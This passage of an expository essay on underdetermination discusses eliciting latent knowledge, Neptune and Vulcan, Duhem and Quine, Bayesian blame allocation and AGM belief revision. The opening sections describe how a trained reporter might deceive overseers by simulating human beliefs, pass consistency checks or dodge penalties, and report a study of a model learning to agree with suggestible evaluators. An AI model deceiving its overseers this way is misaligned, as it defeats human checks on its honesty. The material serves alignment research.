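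One response is to widen the range of cases that people can check. For example, a person could operate the vault, try to fool an observer, and then supply the correct labels. A reporter that copied the observer would fail this test. One that copied a more careful person, who thinks of every trick the operator might have used, would pass but still miss tampering that depends on physics no human understands.

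Christiano and colleagues rejected a proposed training method if they could find one plausible situation in which it would produce a dishonest reporter. Their counterexamples therefore show that a method is not guaranteed to work, but not that it would usually fail.

### Trying to penalize the human simulator

A penalty on complexity might break the tie in the translator's favour, but it can fail when the predictor is very large. A human simulator has to contain a whole account of how people reason, while a translator needs only a dictionary from the predictor's concepts to human ones. The simulator's length depends only on how complicated human reasoning is, but the dictionary grows as the predictor's concepts move away from human ones. If the predictor represents a room as a collection of atoms, "how many people are in the room" could take a very long definition. Simplicity depends on language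 here too, since a short description in human terms may be a long one in the predictor's.

Christiano and colleagues found a penalty on computing time more promising than their earlier ideas. The simulator must work out from scratch what a person would infer, whereas the translator can reuse inferences the predictor has already made. But finding the right ones among perhaps 10^13 internal variables also takes time, and human-style inference may be fairly easy on the training cases. Very hard problems, such as breaking a code, might be too hard for both reporters and so give the translator no advantage. Still, they could not rule out a clever dataset on which honest translation would take less computing time.

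Another proposal is to penalize reporters for relying on results that the predictor computes late. This could favor the translator, which may need only the fate of the diamond, over the simulator, which needs the finished video, the last thing computed. The penalty could fail if a thief first rigs the camera so that it will always show a diamond, and will steal the real one only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is rigged, what people will believe is certain, but whether the theft will happen is not. A reporter under pressure to answer early could then save time by reporting what people will believe.

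Another difference is that the simulator reads only the video, so it would work with many different predictors, while a translator's dictionary fits just one. This suggests penalizing reporters that work with many predictors, but a dishonest reporter could avoid the penalty by carrying a description of its own predictor, checking for a match, and giving nonsense answers with any other predictor. The check adds little to the reporter if the predictor is simple to describe, as a simulation of atoms that all obey the same few laws might be.

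A person could also test the reporter for consistency by comparing its answers in two nearly identical situations, one where tampering is visible and one where it is hidden. If it reports tampering only in the first, it may be simulating a human. But a reporter could pass this test by playing what Christiano and colleagues call the "look consistent game", choosing answers that pass every comparison a person can make. They suspect that some such strategy always exists, since otherwise consistency checks alone would be enough to establish the truth. The strategy may take more work than honest reporting, because the reporter would have to keep millions of false answers consistent, but they admit that their argument on this point is far from conclusive.

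### Later replies

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for better ideas. Its *ELK prize results* describes 197 proposals, of which 32 won between $5,000 and $20,000. Several tried to use the fact that a simulator's answers cannot depend on anything hidden from people.

One could reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state even when the video stays the same. But a reporter could use that state as a source of random numbers to pick any story that fits the video. A popular improvement was to reward answers that help a second AI system do something, such as reconstruct the predictor's internal state. A dishonest reporter could then encode the helpful information in its answers. Consistency checks make this harder, but some facts, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon, are so unrelated to anything else that a reporter could give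 any answer about them without contradicting itself. One could easily leave out questions about the moon, but not questions about tampering, some of which the video always leaves open where tampering is possible.

Other entrants suggested training many reporters and keeping those that agree. This has the same problem as the 2^60 labelings. Human simulators would also agree with one another, and if training favours them, they will be the majority.

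A proposal to build up gradually was harder to refute. It starts with a predictor so simple that translation is the easiest way for the reporter to answer, then improves both in small steps, so that continuing to translate always takes a smaller change than becoming a human simulator. The center's counterexample is a predictor that at some point acquires a second, quite different way of predicting. The reporter then needs a whole new translation method, and a human simulator might be the smaller addition.

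All these arguments compare finished reporters, but training does not work that way, as a sceptical commenter on the forum LessWrong objected under *Article review discovering latent knowledge burns ye et al*. Rewards strengthen particular computations inside a network, so imperfect rewards will not necessarily produce a system that exploits their imperfections. This is a fair objection to anyone who predicts a human simulator, but it does not show that training will produce a translator. Christiano and colleagues had said only that it was not obvious which one training would find.

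In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) told a small language model how reliable its evaluator was, to try to influence which of the rules consistent with its training it would learn. The model saw a one-digit sum with a user's answer and had to say whether the answer was right. Correcting a wrong answer earned 1 point, while agreeing with it earned between 0.5 and 1.5 points, depending on how suggestible the evaluator was. Each training prompt stated the evaluator's suggestibility. The researchers then tested the model with a prompt describing an evaluator who was not suggestible at all, a description it had never seen in training.

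After training with the descriptions, the model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9% after the same training without them. Shuffling the descriptions so that they no longer matched the rewards gave 47.6%, so the extra text alone did not produce the improvement. But the result varied a lot between runs that differed only in their random seed, and in three of the nine runs the model kept its habit of agreeing.

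The Alignment Research Center had considered a similar scheme, in which a reporter learns to imitate a numbered series of better and better human judges and is then asked to imitate one beyond the end of the series. The Center worried that the reporter would learn how the training labels were made, and would behave badly when given a number that the training process could never have produced. The language model did extrapolate in the intended direction in six of the nine runs, but it was judging single-digit sums, so the researchers knew every right answer and could see which runs had failed, which nobody could do with the diamond.

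## Uranus, Mercury and which assumption to blame

In the examples of the emeralds and the diamond in the vault, rival views all fitted what people had checked. People face a different problem when an observation contradicts what they already believe, as when the shopper's friend expected 1,200 grams and the scale showed 1,400. Twice in the nineteenth century, astronomers found that a planet had strayed from the path they had calculated using Newton's theory of gravity. They blamed an unseen planet both times, but were right only once.

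### Two planets off course

William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781. Astronomers then found it in records going back to 1690, where earlier observers had listed it as a star. In 1821 the French astronomer Alexis Bouvard tried to calculate a single Newtonian orbit for all the sightings, old and new, and failed. He left out the old ones as probably inaccurate and made tables of the planet's future positions from the rest, but Uranus soon drifted away from those too. By the mid-1840s it was about two arcminutes from its calculated place, roughly a fifteenth of the Moon's apparent width and far too much to blame on careless observing.

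Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England independently assumed that Newton's theory of gravity was right and the list of planets was incomplete. Astronomers normally use a planet's mass and position to calculate its pull on its neighbours, but Le Verrier and Adams worked backwards from the pull on Uranus to the planet causing it. On 23 September 1846 Johann Galle in Berlin searched where Le Verrier had asked him to and found Neptune within one degree of the predicted position.

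Mercury's orbit is an ellipse, and its perihelion, the point nearest the sun, slowly moves round. Seen from the Earth, it advances by about 5,600 arcseconds a century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Roughly 5,025 arcseconds come from a slow wobble of the Earth's axis, which shifts the coordinates that astronomers use. The pull of the other planets accounts for about 530 more, which leaves about 43 unexplained. Le Verrier put the remainder at 38 when he announced it in 1859, and the American astronomer Simon Newcomb raised it to 43 in 1882.

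Le Verrier again suspected unseen matter, this time one or more small planets between Mercury and the sun. A country doctor, Edmond Lescarbault, soon reported that he had watched a black dot cross the sun's face. Le Verrier believed him, and astronomers began to look for the planet, which they called Vulcan. Others reported seeing it, but nobody could find it where an earlier sighting implied it should be. Photographs taken during total eclipses in the early 1900s, when the Moon hid the sun's glare, showed no such planet.

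In each case there were many other assumptions to blame:

| Assumption | Uranus | Mercury |
|---|---|---|
| The observations are accurate | Bouvard blamed the old sightings, but new ones strayed too | Timings of Mercury's passages across the sun were too precise for this |
| Astronomers have the pull of the known planets right | Le Verrier recalculated the pull of Jupiter and Saturn, and a gap remained | Venus would have to be about a tenth heavier, which would show in the Earth's motion |
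| There is no unknown body nearby | Neptune; others suggested a large moon or a comet | Vulcan, or a ring of small planets |
| Space is practically empty | Some suggested drag from an ether | Hugo von Seeliger blamed dust near the sun |
| The sun is a near-perfect sphere | Too far away to matter | The sun would need a bulge that nobody had measured |
| Gravity weakens with exactly the square of the distance | George Airy, Britain's Astronomer Royal, suspected that the law failed far from the sun | Asaph Hall proposed a slightly different power |

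In 1894 the American astronomer Hall proposed that gravity weakens with distance raised to the power 2 + δ, where δ is very small. An orbit would then turn by about 180° × δ on each circuit. Mercury makes 415 circuits a century, so a turn of 43 arcseconds requires δ to be about 0.00000016. The same law would apply to the Moon. It goes round the Earth about 1,337 times a century, so its orbit should turn by an extra 140 arcseconds or so. Ernest Brown's calculations of the Moon's motion in the early 1900s ruled that out.

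In 1906 the German astronomer Seeliger calculated how much dust near the sun would turn Mercury's orbit at the observed rate. The zodiacal light, a faint glow visible after sunset, was some independent evidence for dust, because dust causes it. But the British scientist Harold Jeffreys later argued that so much dust would shine far more brightly than the zodiacal light does.

Albert Einstein found the missing 43 arcseconds in November 1915. In general relativity, an orbit turns on each circuit by

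6πGM ÷ [c²a(1 − e²)]

radians, where G is the gravitational constant, M the sun's mass, c the speed of light, a half the length of the orbit and e a measure of how elongated it is. For Mercury this is 0.1035 arcseconds, and 415 circuits give 43. Hall had chosen δ to fit Mercury, whereas Einstein had nothing to adjust, because astronomers already knew every quantity in the formula.

Newton's theory was therefore false all along, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in comparing the two cases, but the astronomers who protected it in 1846 found a real planet. Adding an auxiliary assumption can be the right response to a failed prediction even when the theory is wrong.

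### Duhem's argument

Duhem explained that a physicist needs other theories to derive a prediction from a hypothesis, and more theories to read the instruments. If the prediction fails, it follows only that the hypothesis or at least one of these other assumptions is false. Someone who blames the hypothesis is assuming that the others are true, and can be no more certain that the hypothesis is false than that those assumptions are true.

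Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor. A watchmaker can take a stopped watch apart and examine each wheel, but a doctor cannot dissect a patient and has to infer the cause of an illness from its effects on the whole body.

Duhem argued that Newton could not have drawn his law of gravity directly from Kepler's laws of planetary motion, as Newton claimed, because the two contradict each other. If all bodies attract one another, the planets disturb each other's motion, so none of them follows exactly the ellipse that Kepler described. Astronomers test Newton's law by comparing the calculated disturbances with the ones they observe. That comparison also depends on the laws of motion, the optics of telescopes and corrections for the bending of light in the atmosphere, so finding Neptune was a success for all these assumptions together.

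Duhem also showed that it can be reasonable to rescue a hypothesis from a failed prediction. Franz Neumann had held that the vibrations in polarized light are parallel to the plane of polarization. Otto Wiener deduced that a certain arrangement of light beams should then produce dark and bright bands. He found none and concluded that Neumann was wrong. But Henri Poincaré pointed out that Wiener had also assumed that the brightness of light depends on the average kinetic energy of the vibration. If brightness depends on the average potential energy instead, Neumann's view can be kept.

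Duhem's best-known example is Foucault's finding that light travels more slowly in water than in air. It did end the dispute between the particle and wave theories in practice, but Duhem denied that logic required this, for two reasons:

- The particle theory's prediction that light speeds up in water depended on more than the claim that light consists of particles. Newton and his followers had also made assumptions about the forces that water exerts on them. Duhem thought that physicists could have built a particle theory to fit Foucault's result if they had cared to.
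- Refuting the particle theory would not have proved the wave theory, because light might be something else. James Clerk Maxwell had already described it as an electrical disturbance, with no need for vibrations of a mechanical ether.

The first point is the holist problem and the second is the contrastive one. Later physics has supported Duhem on both. Physicists now describe light in terms of photons, which are neither Newton's projectiles nor waves in an ether, and the theory of photons agrees with Foucault's result.

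### Good sense

Duhem wrote that "pure logic is not the only rule for our judgments," and he called the other rule good sense. If one physicist keeps the basic hypotheses and adds corrections, another replaces a basic hypothesis, and both end up fitting the experiments, neither has made a logical mistake. By good sense, though, the second may be rash to overturn a great theory when a small correction would do, or the first may be childish to keep defending a failing theory with endless corrections.

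Duhem illustrates the second failing with the French physicist Jean-Baptiste Biot, who defended the particle theory of light for years by adding one assumption after another while Augustin Fresnel brought new experiments against it. Biot gave up after Foucault's result. Duhem says that logic did not compel him to, but that holding out longer would have shown a lack of good sense.

Aguilar Sandoval (2025) notes in *Pierre Duhem on Induction and Inference in Scientific Discovery* that scholars still argue about exactly what Duhem meant by "good sense". Duhem admitted that good sense is vague and does not come to everyone at the same time, so both sides in a quarrel can claim it. He added that vanity delays it by making physicists too easy on their own theories and too hard on other people's.

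Mercury shows how little guidance good sense gives at the time. Looking for another planet was sensible in 1859, since the same approach had worked for Uranus thirteen years earlier, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes this as a sign that good sense offers little relief from the problem. That seems a bit harsh. Le Verrier's proposal was worth testing, and good sense would have failed only if people had gone on believing in Vulcan after the eclipse photographs. But Duhem's account gave astronomers no way to know how many failed searches were enough, or that they should next question the law of gravity rather than blame dust near the Sun.

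### Quine's web

Quine, who applied Duhem's argument to everything people believe, pictured beliefs as a fabric that touches experience only along its edges. Suppose we believe there are brick houses on Elm Street, go there, and see none. We would normally drop the belief about the houses. But we could also keep it and decide that we are on the wrong street, that we are mistaken about what brick looks like, or that we are hallucinating. Quine thought even the laws of logic could be revised. To simplify quantum mechanics, some people had proposed giving up the law that every statement is either true or false, and he saw no difference in principle between that and replacing Newton's physics with Einstein's.

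Since almost any revision is possible, Quine had to explain why people mostly agree on which one to make. He says they have a "natural tendency to disturb the total system as little as possible", along with a liking for simplicity. When he places a belief about Elm Street near the edge of the fabric of our beliefs and a law of physics nearer the middle, he means only that people are readier to give up the belief about Elm Street. Logicians have since tried to turn the preference for small changes into formal rules.

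The preference for small revisions fits what the astronomers did. Adding a planet left nearly everything else in place, whereas changing the law of gravity meant recalculating every orbit in the solar system. But the preference is not a reliable guide to which assumption is false, since it led them to the right answer about Uranus and the wrong one about Mercury. It makes more sense as advice about what to check first, because astronomers can find out that they are wrong about an extra planet in a few clear nights with a telescope, which is much less work than building a new theory of gravity.

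### Dorling's calculation

Psychologists often regard the habit of protecting a belief with extra assumptions as a flaw in reasoning. Gershman (2019) points out that the same habit led to the discovery of Neptune, and follows philosophers who use probability to work out when it is reasonable. Jon Dorling began this approach in 1979. He used Bayes' theorem to calculate how strongly a scientist should believe each assumption after a failed prediction, given how strongly they believed it before.

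The Moon, for example, appeared to be slowly speeding up. Adams, who had earlier predicted Neptune's position, found that the Newtonian explanation accounted for only about half of the effect. Astronomers kept Newton's theory and gave up the auxiliary assumption that tidal friction is too weak to matter. Tidal friction slows the Earth's rotation, and the lengthening days make the Moon seem to move faster.

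In *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics*, the philosopher Mayo (1997) sets out Dorling's numbers in order to criticize them. Dorling starts with a probability of 0.9 for the theory and 0.6 for the auxiliary assumption. He treats the two as independent, so he multiplies their probabilities to get the prior probability of each combination. The next column gives the probability of what astronomers actually observed if that combination is true.

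| Theory | Auxiliary | Prior | Probability of the observation | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| False | True | 0.06 | 0.001 | 0.00006 |
| True | False | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.018 |
| False | False | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.002 |

The products add up to 0.02006. The theory is true only in the first and third rows, so its new probability is 0.018 ÷ 0.02006, or about 0.897. The auxiliary is true only in the first two rows, so its new probability is 0.00006 ÷ 0.02006, or about 0.003. The failed prediction barely lowers the theory's probability but reduces the auxiliary's almost to zero, even though the scientist had thought both more likely true than false.

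It is natural to suppose that this happens because the theory started out ahead. But if we keep the probabilities of the observation and change only the priors, the blame is surprisingly hard to move:

| Prior: theory | Prior: auxiliary | Afterwards: theory | Afterwards: auxiliary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.897 | 0.003 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.560 | 0.067 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.251 | 0.497 |
| 0.9 | 0.999 | 0.300 | 0.666 |
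| 0.5 | 0.999 | 0.045 | 0.909 |

The auxiliary still gets most of the blame when the priors are exchanged, as in the second row, because the observation is fifty times as probable if the auxiliary is false as it is if only the theory is false. If the theory's prior is 0.9, the auxiliary needs a prior above 0.998 to end up more likely true than false.

The figure of 0.001 therefore matters a great deal, because it expresses the belief that no plausible rival to the theory would lead anyone to expect this observation. For Mercury that was a fair description before 1915. If someone then produces a rival that implies exactly the observed result, and it is the only alternative to the old theory worth considering, the 0.001 becomes 1. With the original priors of 0.9 and 0.6, the probability of the old theory falls to 0.225 and that of the auxiliary rises to 0.75. The blame has moved from the auxiliary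 to the theory without any new observation.

One weakness is that an astronomer in 1900 could fill in that number only by estimating how probable Mercury's 43 arcseconds would be if Newton's theory were wrong. That estimate had to cover every alternative theory, including the ones nobody had thought of. Mayo calls it the catchall factor and doubts that scientists can supply it.

Mayo's main complaint is that the calculation shows where a scientist with certain beliefs will put the blame, while Duhem's problem was where the blame should go. If we swap the theory and the auxiliary in all the probabilities, including the priors, the theory ends up with a probability of 0.003 and the auxiliary with 0.897. Mayo (1996), in *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge*, credits Dorling with admitting that the verdict follows automatically from the scientist's degrees of belief. A Bayesian sees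 this as a strength. Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, argues that the probability calculus puts rational constraints on how scientists change their minds. It does, but the constraints apply only to the step from old beliefs to new ones, so two astronomers who start with very different beliefs can both satisfy them.

Mayo's alternative is to test the auxiliary separately. In her view, scientists accept an excuse for a failed prediction only when there is positive evidence for the excuse itself, and a high opinion of the theory does not count. This is a good description of what the astronomers did. Galle's sighting counted in favour of Neptune, and the eclipse photographs counted against Vulcan, whatever anyone thought of Newton. As Duhem could point out, photographs also depend on assumptions about lenses and photographic plates, but those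 assumptions had passed many tests that had nothing to do with Mercury. A more serious limitation is that separate tests could rule out Vulcan, Venus's extra mass and the dust without showing what should replace Newton's theory.

Michael Strevens accepted the Bayesian approach but objected to the usual version of it. In *The Bayesian Treatment of Auxiliary Hypotheses*, from 2001, he argued that it begs the question against anyone who thinks that Duhem's problem has no solution. He tried instead to isolate the damage that comes purely from learning that the theory and the auxiliary are not both true. If h is the theory's prior probability and a the auxiliary's, and the two are independent, the theory's new probability is

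h(1 − a) ÷ (1 − ha)

With Dorling's priors this gives h a probability of 0.36 ÷ 0.46, or about 0.783, and the same formula with h and a exchanged gives the auxiliary 0.130. The results now depend only on the priors. Both assumptions lose some credibility, and the one that started out less probable loses more. A theory also loses more when its auxiliary is well established, which seems right, because the failure is then harder to blame on the auxiliary.

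Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman replied in 2005 that this simplification is much stronger than it looks and leaves out too much of the problem. In the Moon example, Strevens's formula gives the same answer as Dorling's calculation only if the observation is equally probable in all three of the remaining cases, and Dorling had one of them fifty times less probable than the others. The formula describes a scientist who knows only that the prediction failed, but astronomers usually know more, as they did with the 43 arcseconds. The exact size of that gap counted strongly in favour of Einstein's law, and against Hall's once they applied it to the Moon.

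### Possible and reasonable

Sociologists and some philosophers have drawn a much larger conclusion from Duhem and Quine. If evidence and logic do not determine which belief to give up, they argue, then something else must, such as scientists' careers or political interests. Laudan, in *Demystifying Underdetermination*, attacked the step that this argument starts from, the idea that people can reconcile any theory with any evidence. He distinguished four things that "reconcile" might mean, and Newton's theory and Mercury illustrate them:

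- *The theory is compatible with the evidence.* This is always easy to arrange. A Newtonian can simply stop assuming that there is nothing unknown near the sun. The theory then no longer contradicts the 43 arcseconds, but it no longer predicts anything about Mercury's orbit either.
- *The theory, with its auxiliaries, entails the evidence.* This takes a replacement assumption, such as a cloud of dust of the right mass. Laudan points out that nobody has proved that a suitable replacement always exists, and that Quine conceded as much for a time in the early 1960s.
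- *The theory explains the evidence.* Entailment is not enough for this, since every statement entails itself without explaining itself.
- *The evidence supports the theory.* If Seeliger chooses the mass of his dust to give 43 arcseconds, getting 43 arcseconds is no evidence for the dust.

In Laudan's view, Quine established only that a theory can be kept compatible with the evidence, and no serious student of scientific method has ever thought that this is enough to make a theory acceptable. Dropping an auxiliary assumption without replacing it also causes problems, because the assumption was usually helping to explain other things.

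Laudan makes a similar distinction about how many rivals survive. He leaves open whether every theory has at least one rival that the evidence supports equally well. He finds this possibility harmless because scientists could still reject most theories. The sociologists need the much stronger claim that the evidence supports all the rivals equally. That would make it as reasonable to believe in a flat Earth as in a round one, and Laudan finds no argument for this claim anywhere in Quine.

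The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy develops a Quinean reply to Laudan, who relies on rules of good reasoning to separate reasonable revisions from merely possible ones. In Quine's picture, these rules are beliefs too and are also open to revision. Someone who changes them along with everything else will probably look reasonable by the new rules. Laudan cannot then dismiss the result by appealing to the old rules without assuming what he has to prove.

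This answer has some force against anyone who wants to justify scientific standards from the outside, but it gives less support to the claim that a scientist can reasonably keep any theory. Nobody proposed to save Newton's theory by changing the standards. Le Verrier, Hall and Seeliger all accepted that an explanation of Mercury's orbit must not spoil the account of the other planets or the Moon, and that it should have observable effects beyond Mercury's orbit. Vulcan and Hall's law had failed by those standards before 1915. Einstein's theory met them in 1919, when British astronomers photographed stars near the eclipsed sun and found that the sun's gravity bent their light by about the amount he had predicted, roughly twice what a Newtonian calculation gives.

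## The black swan and the choice of which belief to give up

Quine thought that when experience contradicts people's beliefs, they change as little as possible. But several different changes can be equally small, as the Swedish philosopher Peter Gärdenfors showed with an example. Suppose a woman has caught a bird in a trap and believes that:

1. The bird is a swan.
2. The bird comes from Sweden.
3. Sweden is part of Europe.
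4. All European swans are white.

These beliefs imply that the bird is white. Then she gets a proper look at it, and it is black. She cannot keep all four beliefs, but dropping any one of them removes the contradiction:

| Belief she drops | What she then has in the trap |
|---|---|
| The bird is a swan | A black bird of some other kind, from Sweden |
| The bird comes from Sweden | A black swan from outside Europe |
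| Sweden is part of Europe | A black swan from Sweden, which is not in Europe |
| All European swans are white | A black European swan |

In each row, the three beliefs she keeps and the bird's colour together imply that the belief she drops is false, so the four options contradict one another. Deciding which belief to blame is Duhem's problem.

Each of these options is a *repair*, meaning that it removes the contradiction and drops nothing she could have kept. There are 16 ways to call four statements true or false, and the bird's colour rules out only the one that makes them all true. The other 15 world-views all fit a black bird, but only the four that make a single statement false are repairs.

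Suppose she has several such conflicts that share no beliefs. She can repair each in four ways, independently of the others, so there are 4^m ways to repair m conflicts. For ten conflicts, that is 1,048,576 ways.

The number is smaller if the conflicts share beliefs. Suppose she traps ten black birds and believes that each is a Swedish swan. She can drop the belief that Sweden is in Europe, or the rule that European swans are white. If she keeps both, she has to deny, for each bird, either that it is a swan or that it is from Sweden, which she can do in 2^10 = 1,024 ways. That makes 1,026 repairs, but only two of them drop a single belief. Ten black birds therefore give anyone who prefers to drop few beliefs a reason to suspect a shared assumption, which one black bird did not. But counting does not help her choose between the belief about Sweden and the rule about swans.

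### What the AGM theory requires

The standard formal theory of such changes is usually called AGM, after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, who developed it in *On the logic of theory change* (1985). They represent a person's beliefs by a *belief set*, which contains every sentence that follows from its members. If the set contains "the bird is white", it also contains "the bird is white or the Moon is made of cheese". Nobody has thought of every sentence in such a set, but the philosopher Isaac Levi, whose work in the 1970s prepared the ground for the theory, said that it contains what a person is committed to believing.

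A person can add a belief (*expansion*), give one up (*contraction*), or accept something that may contradict what she already believes (*revision*). Levi's recipe for revision is to contract and then expand. To accept that the bird is not white, she first gives up "the bird is white", along with enough other beliefs that the rest no longer imply it, and then adds "the bird is not white".

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision*, six basic postulates govern revision:

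- The new belief is in the revised set.
- The revised set is consistent, unless the new belief contradicts itself.
- Whatever follows from the revised set is in it.
- Nothing is in it that does not follow from the old beliefs and the new one together.
- If the new belief does not contradict the old ones, she gives nothing up.
- Two logically equivalent ways of putting the new belief lead to the same result.

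All four repairs satisfy these postulates, which do not mention swans or Sweden and cannot favour one repair over another.

### Why both extremes fail

A *remainder* is what is left when someone gives up a belief and as little else as possible. It does not imply the unwanted belief, but it would if she put back anything she had removed. For the four listed beliefs, giving up "the bird is white" can leave any of four remainders, each with three beliefs. A *selection function* picks one or more remainders, and she keeps the beliefs they share. If she can't decide whether to give up the bird's origin or the rule about swans, for example, she can pick both corresponding remainders and give up both beliefs. There are 15 ways to pick at least one of the four remainders, and each drops a different set of beliefs.

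Alchourrón and colleagues proved that a method of contracting a belief set satisfies their six postulates if and only if some selection function produces it. The postulates therefore allow every selection function, including two extreme ones that give absurd results.

One extreme is to keep a single remainder, which seems to be what "give up as little as possible" means. But take a question that has nothing to do with the bird, such as whether it rained in Lima yesterday. Because she believed that the bird was white, her belief set contained both of these sentences:

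- The bird is white or it rained in Lima.
- The bird is white or it did not rain in Lima.

Every remainder contains at least one of the sentences "the bird is white or it rained in Lima" and "the bird is white or it did not rain in Lima". If the first is missing, putting it back must bring back "the bird is white". That can happen only if the remainder already implies that the bird is white if it rained in Lima, which is equivalent to the second sentence. Once she adds that the bird is not white, she can infer from whichever sentence she kept whether it rained in Lima. The same goes for every other question, so seeing a black bird would give her an opinion on everything.

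The other extreme is to keep only what all the remainders share. Suppose she also believes that Paris is in France. Since she believed that the bird was white, her belief set contained "if Paris is in France, the bird is white". That sentence alone does not imply that the bird is white, so some remainder contains it. This remainder cannot also contain "Paris is in France", because together they imply that the bird is white, so she has to give up her belief about Paris. By the same argument, she keeps only the new belief and what follows from it.

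A sensible selection lies somewhere between these extremes. Two further postulates, about giving up "A and B", require her selections to follow a single ordering of the remainders from better to worse, but they do not determine which ordering.

### Where the ordering comes from

Gärdenfors proposed that people should rank their beliefs by *epistemic entrenchment*, which is how useful a belief is in inquiry and deliberation, and give up the least entrenched. Goodman used "entrenchment" differently, for a property that depends on how often people have used a word to make predictions. Gärdenfors's postulates for the ranking concern logical relations between beliefs. For example, a belief cannot be more entrenched than something that follows from it.

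Two people can satisfy all the postulates of belief revision and still disagree about the black swan. An ornithologist who has seen thousands of European swans, and who heard from a stranger that this one is Swedish, will probably give up the belief that it is Swedish. Someone who ringed the bird in a Swedish nest will keep that belief and give up the rule that all European swans are white. Each gives up her least entrenched belief, and the theory gives no further guidance. If they shared what they knew, the ring would be a good reason to believe the second person, but it is evidence about the bird, not part of the logic of belief change.

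Gärdenfors did generally advise keeping laws of nature rather than single facts, because laws explain more. In the example, this favours keeping the rule about swans. People usually do the opposite. In *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?*, Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2025) gave 62 people nine short problems in which new information contradicted a general rule and a fact about a particular case. About 83% of the explanations they could classify implied changing or dropping the rule. For example, if a worried person is concentrating well, the rule that worried people find it hard to concentrate must have exceptions, perhaps because some people have learned to cope.

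This makes sense, since most everyday rules have exceptions. "All European swans are white" has exceptions because black swans, native to Australia, have escaped from parks and collections in Europe. People also changed more beliefs than they had to. In another experiment, 60 people saw the rules spelled out for individual cases, and in the simplest problems they changed 2.14 beliefs on average when one would have been enough.

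*Belief Revision*, a paper on the philosopher John Pollock's website, says that such an ordering may be logically determined but may also reflect personal preference. Under AGM theory, if several remainders tie for best, a person keeps only the beliefs that all of the tied remainders share. The philosophers Lindström and Rabinowicz proposed in 1989 that a belief set can instead have several equally reasonable revisions. Their proposal describes the woman's position more accurately if she has no view about which of the four beliefs is weakest.

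How someone ranks possibilities can also affect whether she ever reaches the truth. *Minimal revision* is a method that keeps a person's ranking as close as it can to the old one when she learns something. Baccini, Christoff and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Afraid of Minimal Revision?*, note that it cannot learn everything that less conservative methods can. It succeeds when there are finitely many possibilities and the learner receives both positive and negative data, though not all of their results hold if some of the data are wrong. They also worked out which initial rankings allow it to learn, so a person who revises this way may never find the truth if she starts with the wrong ranking.

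### Getting a belief back

The most disputed AGM postulate is *recovery*, one of the six for contraction. It requires that if someone gives up a belief and then accepts it again, she gets back everything she lost. This seems right if she thinks she has a dollar in her pocket, doubts it for a moment, and then finds it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two cases where it seems wrong:

- *Cleopatra.* A man reads that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. He learns that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had any children. Then a reliable source tells him that she did have a child. By recovery, he must again believe that she had a son and a daughter.
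- *George.* A woman believes that George is a mass murderer and so a criminal. She gives up the belief that he is a criminal and then learns that he is a shoplifter. Since shoplifters are criminals, recovery requires her to believe again that he is a mass murderer.

The trouble comes from sentences that nobody would think of as beliefs. When the man believed that Cleopatra had a son, his belief set also contained "if she had a child, she had a son". Under recovery, he keeps this sentence when he gives up the belief that she had a child, so when he regains that belief, he also regains the belief that she had a son. Cleopatra did have three sons and a daughter, but his only ground for believing she had a son would be the novel.

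Recovery is hard to replace with something better. Logicians tried a postulate that looks weaker, under which people give up a belief only if it helped to imply the unwanted one, but for belief sets it implies recovery. A method called *severe withdrawal* avoids recovery but connects unrelated beliefs. Suppose someone believes that her car is outside and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*. Under severe withdrawal, there is at least one of these beliefs that she cannot give up without also giving up the other.

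Another option is to use a *belief base*, a list of beliefs that need not contain everything that follows from them. The man's list includes "Cleopatra had a son" but not "if she had a child, she had a son". When he crosses off what he read in the novel, nothing left on the list can restore his belief that she had a son.

The dispute doesn't affect the swan case, because there the new information contradicts the belief she gives up. Once she accepts that the bird is not white, every sentence of the form "if the bird is white, then …" follows from her new belief, so it makes no difference whether she kept it when she gave up the old one. Recovery matters when people lose their reason for believing something without learning that it is false, as when they find out that a source is unreliable.

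### Faulty circuits and contradictory databases

Computer scientists face the same choice when a machine stops working. In 1987 Raymond Reiter worked out a general theory of diagnosis, in which the beliefs at risk are of the form "this part is working". One of his examples is a circuit that adds three binary digits. It has five gates, and for the inputs 1, 0 and 1 they should behave like this:

| Gate | Inputs | Correct output |
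|---|---|---|
| X1 (1 if its inputs differ) | The first two digits, 1 and 0 | 1 |
| X2 (1 if its inputs differ) | The output of X1 and the last digit, 1 | 0 (the sum digit) |
| A1 (1 if both inputs are 1) | The first two digits, 1 and 0 | 0 |
| A2 (1 if both inputs are 1) | The output of X1 and the last digit, 1 | 1 |
| O1 (1 if either input is 1) | The outputs of A1 and A2 | 1 (the carry digit) |

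Suppose the sum digit comes out as 1 and the carry digit as 0, so both are wrong. If X1 and X2 were both working, the sum digit would be right, so at least one of them is faulty. If X1, A2 and O1 were all working, the carry digit would be right, so at least one of those is faulty too. Reiter called such groups *conflict sets*, and proved that the possible diagnoses are exactly the minimal sets of parts that include at least one member of every conflict set. Here there are three: X1 alone, X2 with A2, and X2 with O1.

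An engineer can narrow down the possible faults by measuring the output of X1. If it is 0, X1 is faulty and the other components may all be working. If it is 1, X1 gave the right output, so X2 is faulty, and so is either A2 or O1.

Even without measuring, it makes sense to suspect X1. If each gate fails one time in a thousand, independently of the others, a fault in X1 alone is about 500 times as probable as the two double faults combined. Preferring small changes is a good guide to the truth here because gates rarely fail and one failure does not usually cause another. In the swan example, all four repairs drop one belief, so we can't choose among them this way unless we know how often people are wrong about species, origins and general rules.

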